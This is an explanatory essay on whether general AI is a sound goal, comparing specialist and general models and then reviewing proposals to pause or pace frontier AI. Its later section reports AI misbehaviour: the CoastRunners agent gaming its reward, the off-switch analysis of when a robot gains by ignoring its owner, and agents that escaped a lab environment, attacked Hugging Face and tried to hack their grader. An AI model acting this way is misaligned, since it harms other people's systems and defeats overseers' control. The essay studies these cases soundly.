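On a podcast in December 2025, LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Universal intelligence, as Legg and Hutter defined it, requires success in every computable environment. Hassabis meant something weaker, an architecture that could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models both come close to this, though he accepted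 that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. He also found it amazing that people could invent chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues answered that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if a brain could in principle learn anything computable, its memory, time and attention are limited, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, an eight-by-eight grid of black and white squares can form 2^64 different pictures, or about 18 billion billion. If someone sorted these pictures into two piles at random, remembering which pile each belongs to would take one bit per picture. If each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses stored ten bits, the brain could remember the pile for only about one picture in 18,000.

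This supports LeCun's claim about universal intelligence, but nobody needs to memorise random piles of pictures. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes LeCun as saying that people are "general in all of the problems that we can imagine". That is general enough for most purposes, just as a doctor who treats only people can still be called a general practitioner. Someone could also agree that human abilities are a specialised collection and still want to build a machine that has them. The dispute about whether human intelligence is general is therefore mainly about whether AGI has the right name, and it leaves open whether to build it.

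### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues set three criteria for a goal that is supposed to guide a whole field:

1. **Feasible:** Theory must not rule it out.
2. **Consistent:** If a definition claims generality, what it describes must really be general.
3. **Assessable:** There must be a clear way to measure progress, and the goal should suggest smaller goals and strategies.

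They find that the popular definitions of AGI all fail at least one criterion. Universal intelligence is not feasible with finite resources. Hassabis has described AGI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task people can do, which they consider inconsistent because it leaves out physical tasks and tasks people can't do. They think nobody could assess whether a system meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, because the list of economically valuable tasks keeps growing.

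Their replacement, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), would learn to exceed people at any task people can do and to perform useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. It could consist of many specialised parts engineered to work together. They expect two methods to help. In self-supervised learning, a system learns from unlabelled data by predicting parts of it from other parts. A world model is an internal simulation that lets a system predict the effects of an action before taking it.

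They also think the field has concentrated too heavily on language models that write one word or word fragment at a time. LeCun has argued that errors in such models compound. If each step goes wrong with probability e, the chance that all n steps are correct is (1 − e)^n. With e at 1%, this is 37% for 100 steps and about one in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. Current models can notice mistakes and go back, or rely on software that checks their work, as Lean checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge made with Claude.

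SAI would meet many definitions of AGI, so aiming for it mainly changes which research counts as progress. A laboratory that wanted SAI would care less about how many exams its model can pass and more about how quickly the model learns something new. In 2026 Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on its Gemini models, identified this weakness in today's models. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that he would probably have called them AGI seven years ago, but that they still can't learn from experience.

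SAI does not clearly meet the three criteria either. Its feasibility is uncertain because nobody has shown that one system could learn to surpass people at every human task. Speed of adaptation is also hard to measure, because the result depends on whether you count time or games. DeepMind's AlphaZero started in 2017 with only the rules of chess and overtook a leading chess program after four hours of playing against itself, which is far faster than any person learns. But it used thousands of specialised chips, and its full nine-hour training run took 44 million games, so it learned far more slowly than a child in terms of games needed. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. Someone would have to choose them before measuring anything, and people who disagree about what AGI should include would probably disagree about this too.

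### A collection of services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, had already described how specialised systems could add up to something as capable as AGI. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, was then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He proposed "Comprehensive AI Services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, whereas many people who wrote about superintelligence imagined a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goal.

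LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Such a system can have very broad knowledge and still do a narrow job. In Drexler's main example, translation, the system takes in a text, returns another text and stops. An excellent translator might need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use this knowledge only to translate the text it is given.

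The collection becomes comprehensive because some of the services build new ones. Suppose a museum wants a system that spots early signs of decay in old film, and none exists. One service would interpret the request and ask the museum to clarify it, others would design, build and test the system, and another would monitor it in use. The finished system would not rewrite itself, so engineers could test it thoroughly before release. Competing services could also look for flaws in each other's work. Drexler wrote that the "C" in the name, for "comprehensive", is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. He agreed that machines could have general abilities but disputed how to organise them.

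A month after Drexler's report, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he acknowledged that he had "envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services", but that a single technology was now translating, summarising, writing code and answering medical questions. He had argued that an AGI would be needlessly complex because its makers would have to fit every function into one system. He conceded that language models had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively.

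He still thought that the services model described how people use AI, because they give a general model a particular job through extra training or instructions. A software company can now get two services from one model by telling one copy to write a program and another to look for bugs in it. So even if Drexler is right that work should go to systems with limited jobs, it doesn't follow that anyone should design a separate system for each job. Goldfeder and colleagues also need to claim that separately designed specialists perform better.

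### No Free Lunch

One argument for specialised systems rests on the No Free Lunch theorem, which the physicist David Wolpert and others proved in several versions in the 1990s. According to the theorem, no learning method is better than any other on average over all possible problems.

Suppose a problem has three inputs, A, B and C, and each has a label of either 0 or 1. There are eight possible ways to label them. A learner sees that A is 0 and B is 1, and has to predict C. Only two of the eight labellings fit what it has seen:

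| Labelling | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If all eight labellings were equally likely at the start, these two are still equally likely, so C is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Any learner is therefore right half the time, whether it predicts 0, predicts 1 or uses an elaborate rule based on A and B. More data would not help. With 999 of 1,000 inputs labelled, the last label would still be a coin toss. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the general result: with k possible labels, every learner has an average error rate of (k − 1)/k on inputs it has not seen. For the ten digits, that is 90%, which is no better than guessing.

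The result depends on treating every labelling as equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter point out that, under this assumption, a thousand years of blue skies give no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow instead of a green one. They propose giving more weight to simple patterns, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A short program can print a million ones, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses usually has to list them all. If simple patterns are more likely, some learners beat guessing on average. But their first proof guarantees only a small advantage, and their better method needs well-chosen training data and more computation than any real computer could finish.

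Most possible data are not simple. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of zeros and ones of a given length can be shortened by 20 digits or more. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, showed that real data are much simpler. They took tables of data on airline delays, clicks on advertisements and other subjects, rearranged the numbers as pictures and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks learned the tables well enough for the researchers to prove limits on their error rates for new cases, although the position of a number in the picture meant nothing. They also found that language models assign higher probability to simple sequences before any training. A learner with this bias can do well in many unrelated domains because data from those domains tend to be simple too.

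The theorem therefore rules out a machine that is good at everything computable, an idea Hassabis had already given up. It doesn't show that a specialised medical system will beat a general one at medicine, because the specialised system also does no better than guessing when averaged over all possible problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues' other argument is that finite resources spread over endless tasks leave almost nothing for each. This would be decisive if the tasks had nothing in common, but a model that learns grammar, arithmetic and everyday facts for one task can use them for thousands of others. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on related tasks can help, but reply that tasks can also compete for space in a network, so that learning one makes the system worse at another, an effect called negative transfer. Experiments are needed to determine whether the help outweighs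 the interference.

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of their many subnetworks, or "experts", as a sign that even apparently general models work best by specialising internally. But when Albert Jiang and colleagues at the French company Mistral AI examined such a model in 2024, they found no obvious division by subject. The model sent biology and philosophy texts to its experts in similar proportions. Goldfeder and colleagues also expect a generalist to lose to a protein-folding specialist "unless it internally recovers specialization". If every general model that wins is assumed to have specialised internally, no result could refute this prediction, so a fair test has to compare systems by how people built them.

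### Language models for finance and medicine

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, trained on roughly equal amounts of financial documents and general text. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared the two models with each other and with small models that other researchers had each trained for a single task, using scores out of 100.

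| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a sentence of financial news is positive or negative | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judge the attitude to a particular subject in news and online posts | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Sort headlines about commodity prices | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Find the names of people, places and organisations in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
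| Answer a series of questions that require calculations from financial reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, by as much as 35 points. But the small models were far ahead of both at sorting headlines and finding names. The best name-finder used a statistical method from 2001. Its success depended on having the right training examples, as it scored 83 after training on similar financial agreements and only 17 after training on ordinary news.

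Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have won because it was larger. If so, the comparison doesn't show that financial training was a mistake, since a model as large as GPT-4 with the same financial training might have done better still. But GPT-4 was larger because OpenAI could spread its costs over customers in every industry, while Bloomberg had to justify its model by its value in finance. Breadth can therefore increase the budget, an economic advantage of generality that the argument about dividing a fixed budget leaves out.

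Medicine seemed a better case for specialisation. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model with further training on medical questions, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4% when researchers showed it five fixed examples first. Then Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, raised its score to 90.2% without changing the model. Their method, Medprompt, has three steps:

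1. For each exam question, a program finds the five most similar questions in a collection with known answers.
2. It shows GPT-4 these questions along with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for them earlier, having discarded any reasoning that led to a wrong answer.
3. GPT-4 answers the exam question five times with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

With this method, GPT-4 made 27% fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with its own explanations and 83.8% with explanations written by medical experts. None of the method's steps is specific to medicine, and it improved GPT-4's scores about as much in fields such as law, accounting and philosophy.

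The victory was less complete than these figures suggest. On questions about research abstracts, GPT-4 led by only 82.0% to 81.8%. Its example questions came from the exam's own training set, which gave it some test-specific help. The researchers worked at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. And because Med-PaLM 2 was a general model adapted through further training, the experiment compared that method with careful prompting. It did not test a medical system built from scratch.

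### The 2026 dispute over medical assistants

Companies now sell such assistants to doctors. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI answer clinical questions, and OpenEvidence has trained its model on medical literature. In December 2025, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, compared both products with three general-purpose models. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version with newer models in June 2026. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores. Google's Gemini answered 97.4% of the licensing-exam questions correctly, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. In open-ended conversations about health, the general models scored 77.0% to 88.0%, and the medical products scored 62.6% and 61.3%.

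Both companies attacked the study, as Spichak (2026) describes in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. General models may have seen the questions and answers during their training, and the researchers had used other AI models to grade the answers. One reviewer of the first version, whose report is in the journal's *Peer Review File*, thought its main observation might be right but found "fundamental flaws" in its design. The researchers then added 100 questions from real physicians' queries. Twelve physicians judged the answers without knowing which system had written them, and the general models won again. This comparison is the best evidence in the study, though 100 questions is not many and the physicians may have favoured more fluent answers.

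OpenEvidence also alleged that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had asked for access to its software to build their own medical AI. The researchers stand by their work and say they made the required disclosures. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence beat the general models, but OpenEvidence had helped collect the data and had paid the physicians who judged the answers. As Spichak stresses, nobody has shown that either kind of system makes patients healthier.

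One of the doctors Spichak interviewed, Adam Rodman of the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model for a second opinion. Another, the paediatrician Joel Selanikio, gets better answers from OpenEvidence, partly because it gives references and has a layout designed for clinicians. A company could add those features to a general model, so they are reasons to build a specialised product but not necessarily a specialised model.

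### Olympiad mathematics

DeepMind has tried both specialised and general systems on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students with six hard problems. In July 2024 it entered two specialised systems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in the formal language Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days.

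At the next year's Olympiad, an advanced version of DeepMind's general-purpose model Gemini solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, and finished within the students' time limit of four and a half hours.

This result is striking because the same company had every reason to make both attempts succeed. But Gemini also benefited from another year of progress, special training in mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions and general hints about Olympiad problems. The earlier systems were not purely specialised either, since AlphaProof practised on about a million problems that a Gemini model had translated into Lean. AlphaProof also had one lasting advantage, because a computer could check its proofs, whereas people had to read Gemini's.

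### Proteins and mammograms

The best example of a successful specialised system also comes from Hassabis's company. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, which can take biologists months of laboratory work to determine. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins in a contest whose organisers kept the answers secret. Its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about one ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next-best method's error was almost three times as large. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

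AlphaFold had advantages that few projects have. Biologists had spent decades building a public archive of about 170,000 protein structures, and anyone could measure precisely how far a prediction was from the actual structure. Language models learn mainly from text, which contains much discussion of proteins but few lists of atomic positions. A general model can, however, run AlphaFold to get a protein's structure.

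AlphaFold also helps explain why Goldfeder and colleagues can accept Sutton's Bitter Lesson. They expect built-in knowledge about proteins to become less useful as computing power grows, but they expect training a system only on proteins to remain useful. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, fits this view well, since its designers removed some of the earlier version's biological and geometrical assumptions. However, they also extended it to DNA and potential drugs, which made it more general.

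A specialised system has also passed a large randomised trial, a kind of test that general models rarely face. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast-cancer screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With it, a specialised program scored each mammogram's risk and marked suspicious areas, and usually only the riskiest mammograms went to two radiologists while the rest went to one. In the full results, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not cause more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference could have been due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

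The trial shows that a specialised program can improve screening, but it compared the program with radiologists, not with a general model. General models have done poorly on mammograms in other studies. In August 2025 Qiang Li and colleagues at Emory University found that GPT-5 detected 63.5% of cancers and correctly cleared 52.3% of healthy cases, while estimates for radiologists are close to 90% on both measures. Newer models are probably better, but they would need to improve a lot before anyone would let them decide which mammograms need a second reader.

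### Which tasks favour which design

Specialising in a task has worked better than specialising in a subject. BloombergGPT and Med-PaLM 2 covered whole subjects, and general models soon beat both. A financial analyst or a doctor has to read, reason, calculate and explain, and the makers of general models spend most of their money on improving these abilities. The specialised systems that have held their lead do something much narrower, such as finding names in contracts, predicting the shapes of proteins or scoring mammograms. The case for specialisation is therefore strongest for tasks with a fixed form, a clear score and many reliable examples, especially if the data are not text.

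General models have the advantage when the task keeps changing or few examples exist. The name-finder whose score dropped from 83 to 17 when it was trained on the wrong kind of document would be a bad choice for an office that receives many kinds. A general model can often take on a new text task when given a paragraph of instructions, whereas a specialised model needs another round of training. Goldfeder and colleagues want to judge systems by how fast they adapt, but many of the best systems by that measure are general ones, which is a difficulty for their argument.

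Cost can make a specialised system the better choice. A bank that sorts millions of headlines a day may prefer a small model that is both cheaper to run and more accurate. A hospital also has reason to want a system that does not change, because clinical trials can take years. The Swedish trial took more than four years from the first patient to the full results, and ChatGPT appeared in the last weeks of recruitment. If the researchers had been testing a general-purpose model, its maker would have replaced it several times before they could publish. A laboratory that wants to help radiologists still has good reasons to build a mammogram reader, but one that plans a language model for lawyers should first consider how good next year's general models will be at law.

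## The case for not building general intelligence, or not yet

Most of the critics discussed so far call AGI a poor target because it is too vague or because narrower work produces results sooner. Others object to the goal because researchers may well reach it. Turing raised this worry when the field was just beginning, though he did not suggest that anyone stop trying to build thinking machines. In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, he argued that such machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and predicted that they would take control. In a BBC talk the same year, he considered "turning off the power at strategic moments" to keep them subservient, but thought people would feel greatly humbled even if that worked.

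### The argument in four steps

Stuart Russell gave the best-known modern version of the argument in *Human Compatible*. It goes roughly like this:

1. People can't write down everything they want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and forgot about his dinner.
2. A capable machine pursues the objective it has, even if its makers meant something else, and it finds means they did not foresee.
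3. People may be unable to correct it. Russell's example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".
4. So nobody should build a machine that could outwit everyone until there is good reason to think it is safe.

OpenAI researchers encountered the first two steps in 2016, when they rewarded a program for its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% more than human players.

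Russell's remedy for the third step is to build machines that are unsure what people want. In 2016 he, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel showed why this might help with a model called the off-switch game. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40% chance of losing the owner 10. If it acts at once, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it first lets the owner decide whether to switch it off, and the owner allows good plans and stops bad ones, it can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it does better by leaving the switch alone. More generally, if U is the plan's value to the owner, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than E[U], the value of acting at once, or 0, the value of shutting down.

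The result depends on the owner's judgment. If the owner makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, and once e exceeds 40% the robot does better to ignore the owner. This is a problem because the machines Russell worries about would be much better than people at foreseeing what a plan will do. A robot that is certain its plan is good also gains nothing by waiting, even if the plan is bad.

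The fourth step is the judgment that AI developers should have to show their systems are safe before releasing them. Governments require this of drug companies, but let software companies release a product and fix it later. Russell wants AI to be treated like medicine, but someone who thinks the risk is tiny will see no reason for that.

Large language models have weakened the first step. A model trained on millions of conversations has learned that someone who asks for coffee doesn't want a child knocked over on the way. It remains uncertain whether training makes a model act on what it has learned, which is much of what researchers mean by "alignment".

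### The attack on Hugging Face

In the most serious real example, in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet from the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, the AI company, for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said it learned of this only when Hugging Face reported it days later. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The failure resembles that of the CoastRunners boat, but this one affected other people's computers.

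The state's lawyers blame OpenAI rather than a rogue machine. They call the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company had allegedly removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in an environment with known kinds of flaws. If that is right, a careful company could have prevented the attack, which favours ordinary safety rules over a ban. But Russell's argument also predicts what the agents did once nobody was watching. The attack is weaker evidence about his third step, because nobody had noticed what the agents were doing and so nobody had tried to stop them.

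Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same flaws could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a forecast, and he runs a rival of OpenAI. But OpenAI's own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports.

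### What each programme would still allow

People who accept some version of this argument disagree about what to stop. The main proposals come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks; its co-founder, the physicist Anthony Aguirre; Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer who helped invent the attention mechanism; Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft's AI division; employees of the leading AI companies; and Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

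| Proposal | What it would stop | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Superintelligence, until two conditions hold | Anything less capable, including human-level AI |
| Aguirre, March 2025 | Systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence | Systems that lack at least one of the three |
| Bengio's Scientist AI, February 2025 | Very capable agents, until someone can make them safe | A very capable system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own |
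| Suleyman's humanist superintelligence, November 2025 | Unbounded, highly autonomous superintelligence | Superhuman systems for fields such as medicine |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Everything, while governments prepare ways to slow down |
| Amodei, November 2026 | AI that builds its successors without people, and models the government finds too dangerous | Continued progress to AGI and beyond, at a slower pace |

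The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The early signatories were an unusual mix. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan, alongside Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the deep-learning pioneer Hinton. Bengio, Russell and Steve Wozniak also signed, and tens of thousands of others soon followed.

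Russell said at the time that the Statement was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. But it would amount to a ban if nobody could meet its conditions. The Statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or how the public would express its support, and scientists may never agree about the safety of a machine that nobody has built. It also leaves companies free to build AGI, which could then do much of the research needed for superintelligence, and companies would find it hardest to stop at that point.

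Aguirre would stop earlier. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy. AlphaFold is highly intelligent but neither general nor autonomous, and a self-driving car is autonomous but does only one thing. He would make developers of systems that are strong in all three strictly liable for harm, so that victims would not have to prove negligence. He would also cap computing at 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one. A computer running at the second limit would take about 116 days to reach the first.

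A fixed cap on the computing used to train a model becomes less restrictive as methods improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^27 operations today would need about 5.5 × 10^24 in five years. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, although research might slow if nobody could train the largest models.

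Bengio wants to build intelligent AI that has no goals. His Scientist AI would have one part that proposes theories to explain data and another that answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighting each theory by its probability given the data. It could also act as a guardrail for other systems by estimating the chance that a proposed action will do harm and blocking the action if that chance is above a limit, such as 1%. Suppose one theory, 90% likely, puts the chance of harm at 0.1%, and a rival theory, 10% likely, puts it at 30%. A system that used only the more likely theory would approve the action. Scientist AI would average the two, get about 3.1%, and block it. Bengio's 2025 paper argued that such a system could be both powerful and safe, but did not demonstrate one.

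Suleyman's proposal is the least restrictive of those that set a different target. He wants superhuman systems that work on particular problems, within limits, for people's benefit. One of his examples is Microsoft's medical system, which in 2025 diagnosed about 85% of a set of difficult published cases, compared with 20% for doctors working without colleagues or reference books. But the best version of that system directed a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Suleyman's limits therefore apply to the product more than to the research behind it, and someone still has to build the general model. He does not expect companies to manage this alone, and told *The Axios Show* that "there is no path forward without regulation" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

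### Slowing down without stopping

The employees' letter asks for much less. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 people at the leading companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter "doesn't call for a stop or a pause". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, soon counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Pachocki, Amodei and Ilya Sutskever.

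By September Amodei did want to press it. He thought the 2023 proposal to pause had made little sense, because studying the alignment of that year's models was like studying human psychology in bacteria. The models of 2026 can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can now study these behaviors. AI had also begun to speed up AI research considerably. He wrote that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

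Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first, the benefits are large and he thinks companies can build AI safely. He proposes laws with five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
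- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block training or release.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before it could help to build later models.
- The government would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

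Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period and postponed training its next model from November to January. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses his group's model to estimate that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He estimates that Anthropic's postponed training run would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. These estimates are very uncertain, but if they are roughly right, the waiting period would cause a much shorter delay than the year or two that Amodei said would help. The rest of the delay would have to come from Amodei's fifth principle, which is the least detailed.

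Lifland, who works on AI forecasting, would pause AI research now, seek an agreement with China, and resume slowly only if that fails. He and Amodei disagree about policy mostly because he thinks safety will take many years, while Amodei thinks a shorter delay could do a lot of good.

OpenAI's proposed ceiling on superintelligence could miss large gains in capability. Constantin reports that the company wants to measure progress by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Perplexity is easy to compute and compare, but better software around a model, or training by trial and error, can make it a far more capable agent without making it much better at predicting text.

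### What the public wants

The public is more cautious than the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults from autumn 2025. In it, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. On expert-level AI, which is closer to AGI, more people wanted to wait until it is proven safe (40%) than wanted it never to be developed (17%).

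The institute published the poll three days before the Statement, and respondents had read the institute's descriptions of the technology, so the exact numbers are somewhat suspect. Still, better wording probably wouldn't turn 5% into strong public buy-in. Most of the AI researchers in the AAAI survey, however, opposed halting work on AGI until people can fully control it.

### "Someone else will build it"

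The usual objection is that a company or country that stops will lose to one that doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem in terms of game theory. Suppose two labs each value a joint pause at 3, a joint race at 1, racing alone at 4 and pausing alone at 0. Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by pausing together.

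The answer changes if the labs believe the danger argument. A lab that thinks it might lose control of superintelligence should value racing alone at less than 4. If it values racing alone at only 2, it will want to pause when it expects its rival to pause. Pausing alone is still the worst outcome, so each lab has to be sure the other is pausing. The labs then need inspection more than punishment, which is a good argument for putting evaluators inside the companies.

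An agreement between countries would be harder to verify. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and secretly ran a huge programme to make them. Training a frontier model is easier to detect than producing anthrax, because it takes enormous data centres full of chips that few companies can make. Amodei would combine slower development at home with strict controls on sending chips to China. Lifland replies that America would need a lead of many years, which he thinks it is nowhere near having, so a deal is probably unavoidable. Neither plan works well if China is determined to race and finds other chips.

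The objection is also convenient for those who make it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic races to superintelligence to set an example on safety, which pushes its rivals to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

### Tools that turn into agents

Aguirre and Bengio rely on keeping autonomy out of powerful systems, but anyone with access to a model can add it. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the programmer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a program that prompted GPT-4 for the next step towards a goal, carried out the step, and prompted it again with the result. GPT-4 was bad at this, but its successors are good at it, and companies now sell them as agents. The same loop would work with a pure predictor. If a system can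 predict which of a thousand plans is most likely to make money, a short program can carry out that plan.

So a safe design is not enough, and someone also has to control who can use the system and what they connect it to. Aguirre's liability rules and limits on running models are meant to provide that control. Bengio would use Scientist AI to check what agents do, but this helps only if the agents' owners agree to the check. Both proposals are much more plausible for a few closely guarded systems than for models that anyone can download.

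### The cost of waiting

Delaying AGI would also mean that people die whom it could have saved. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, and if AGI would prevent half of those deaths (a generous assumption), each year of delay would lead to 30 million deaths. Even so, a small reduction in the risk of extinction can outweigh this. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it reduces the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 30 million / 8.2 billion, or about 0.4 percentage points.

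Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the danger argument, reached a less cautious conclusion in a 2026 paper. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without it. If it could give people much longer lives, he argued, existing people should often accept a high risk, and the best plan may be to develop the capability quickly and pause briefly before using it fully. His paper deliberately considers only people who already exist. Someone who also cares about future generations has far more to lose from extinction and should be willing to wait longer.

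The harm done by waiting also depends on which AI work stops. The Statement's organisers want AI tools for medicine to continue, and AlphaFold or a mammogram reader would be legal under every proposal in the table. Waiting would therefore delay only the cures that a general machine could find but specialised systems and today's models can't, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

### Whose interests does the warning serve?

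David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs but the many businesses with small custom models can't. A $10 million audit would take 0.1% of a $10 billion company's revenue and half of a $20 million company's. Most of Amodei's rules would cover only frontier models, which a $20 million company can't afford to train, so the objection is stronger if lawmakers set the threshold low enough to include smaller models. Some safety advocates want a low threshold because people can download small models and remove their safeguards.

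Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers to let people sue over harmful products. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. Lawsuits work best when the harm leaves someone to sue and a company rich enough to pay, and the worst cases in the danger argument meet neither condition. Karpf (2026), writing from the opposite political direction in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the leading company set the pace. That objection is a good reason to have a government set it, as Amodei's November plan mostly does.

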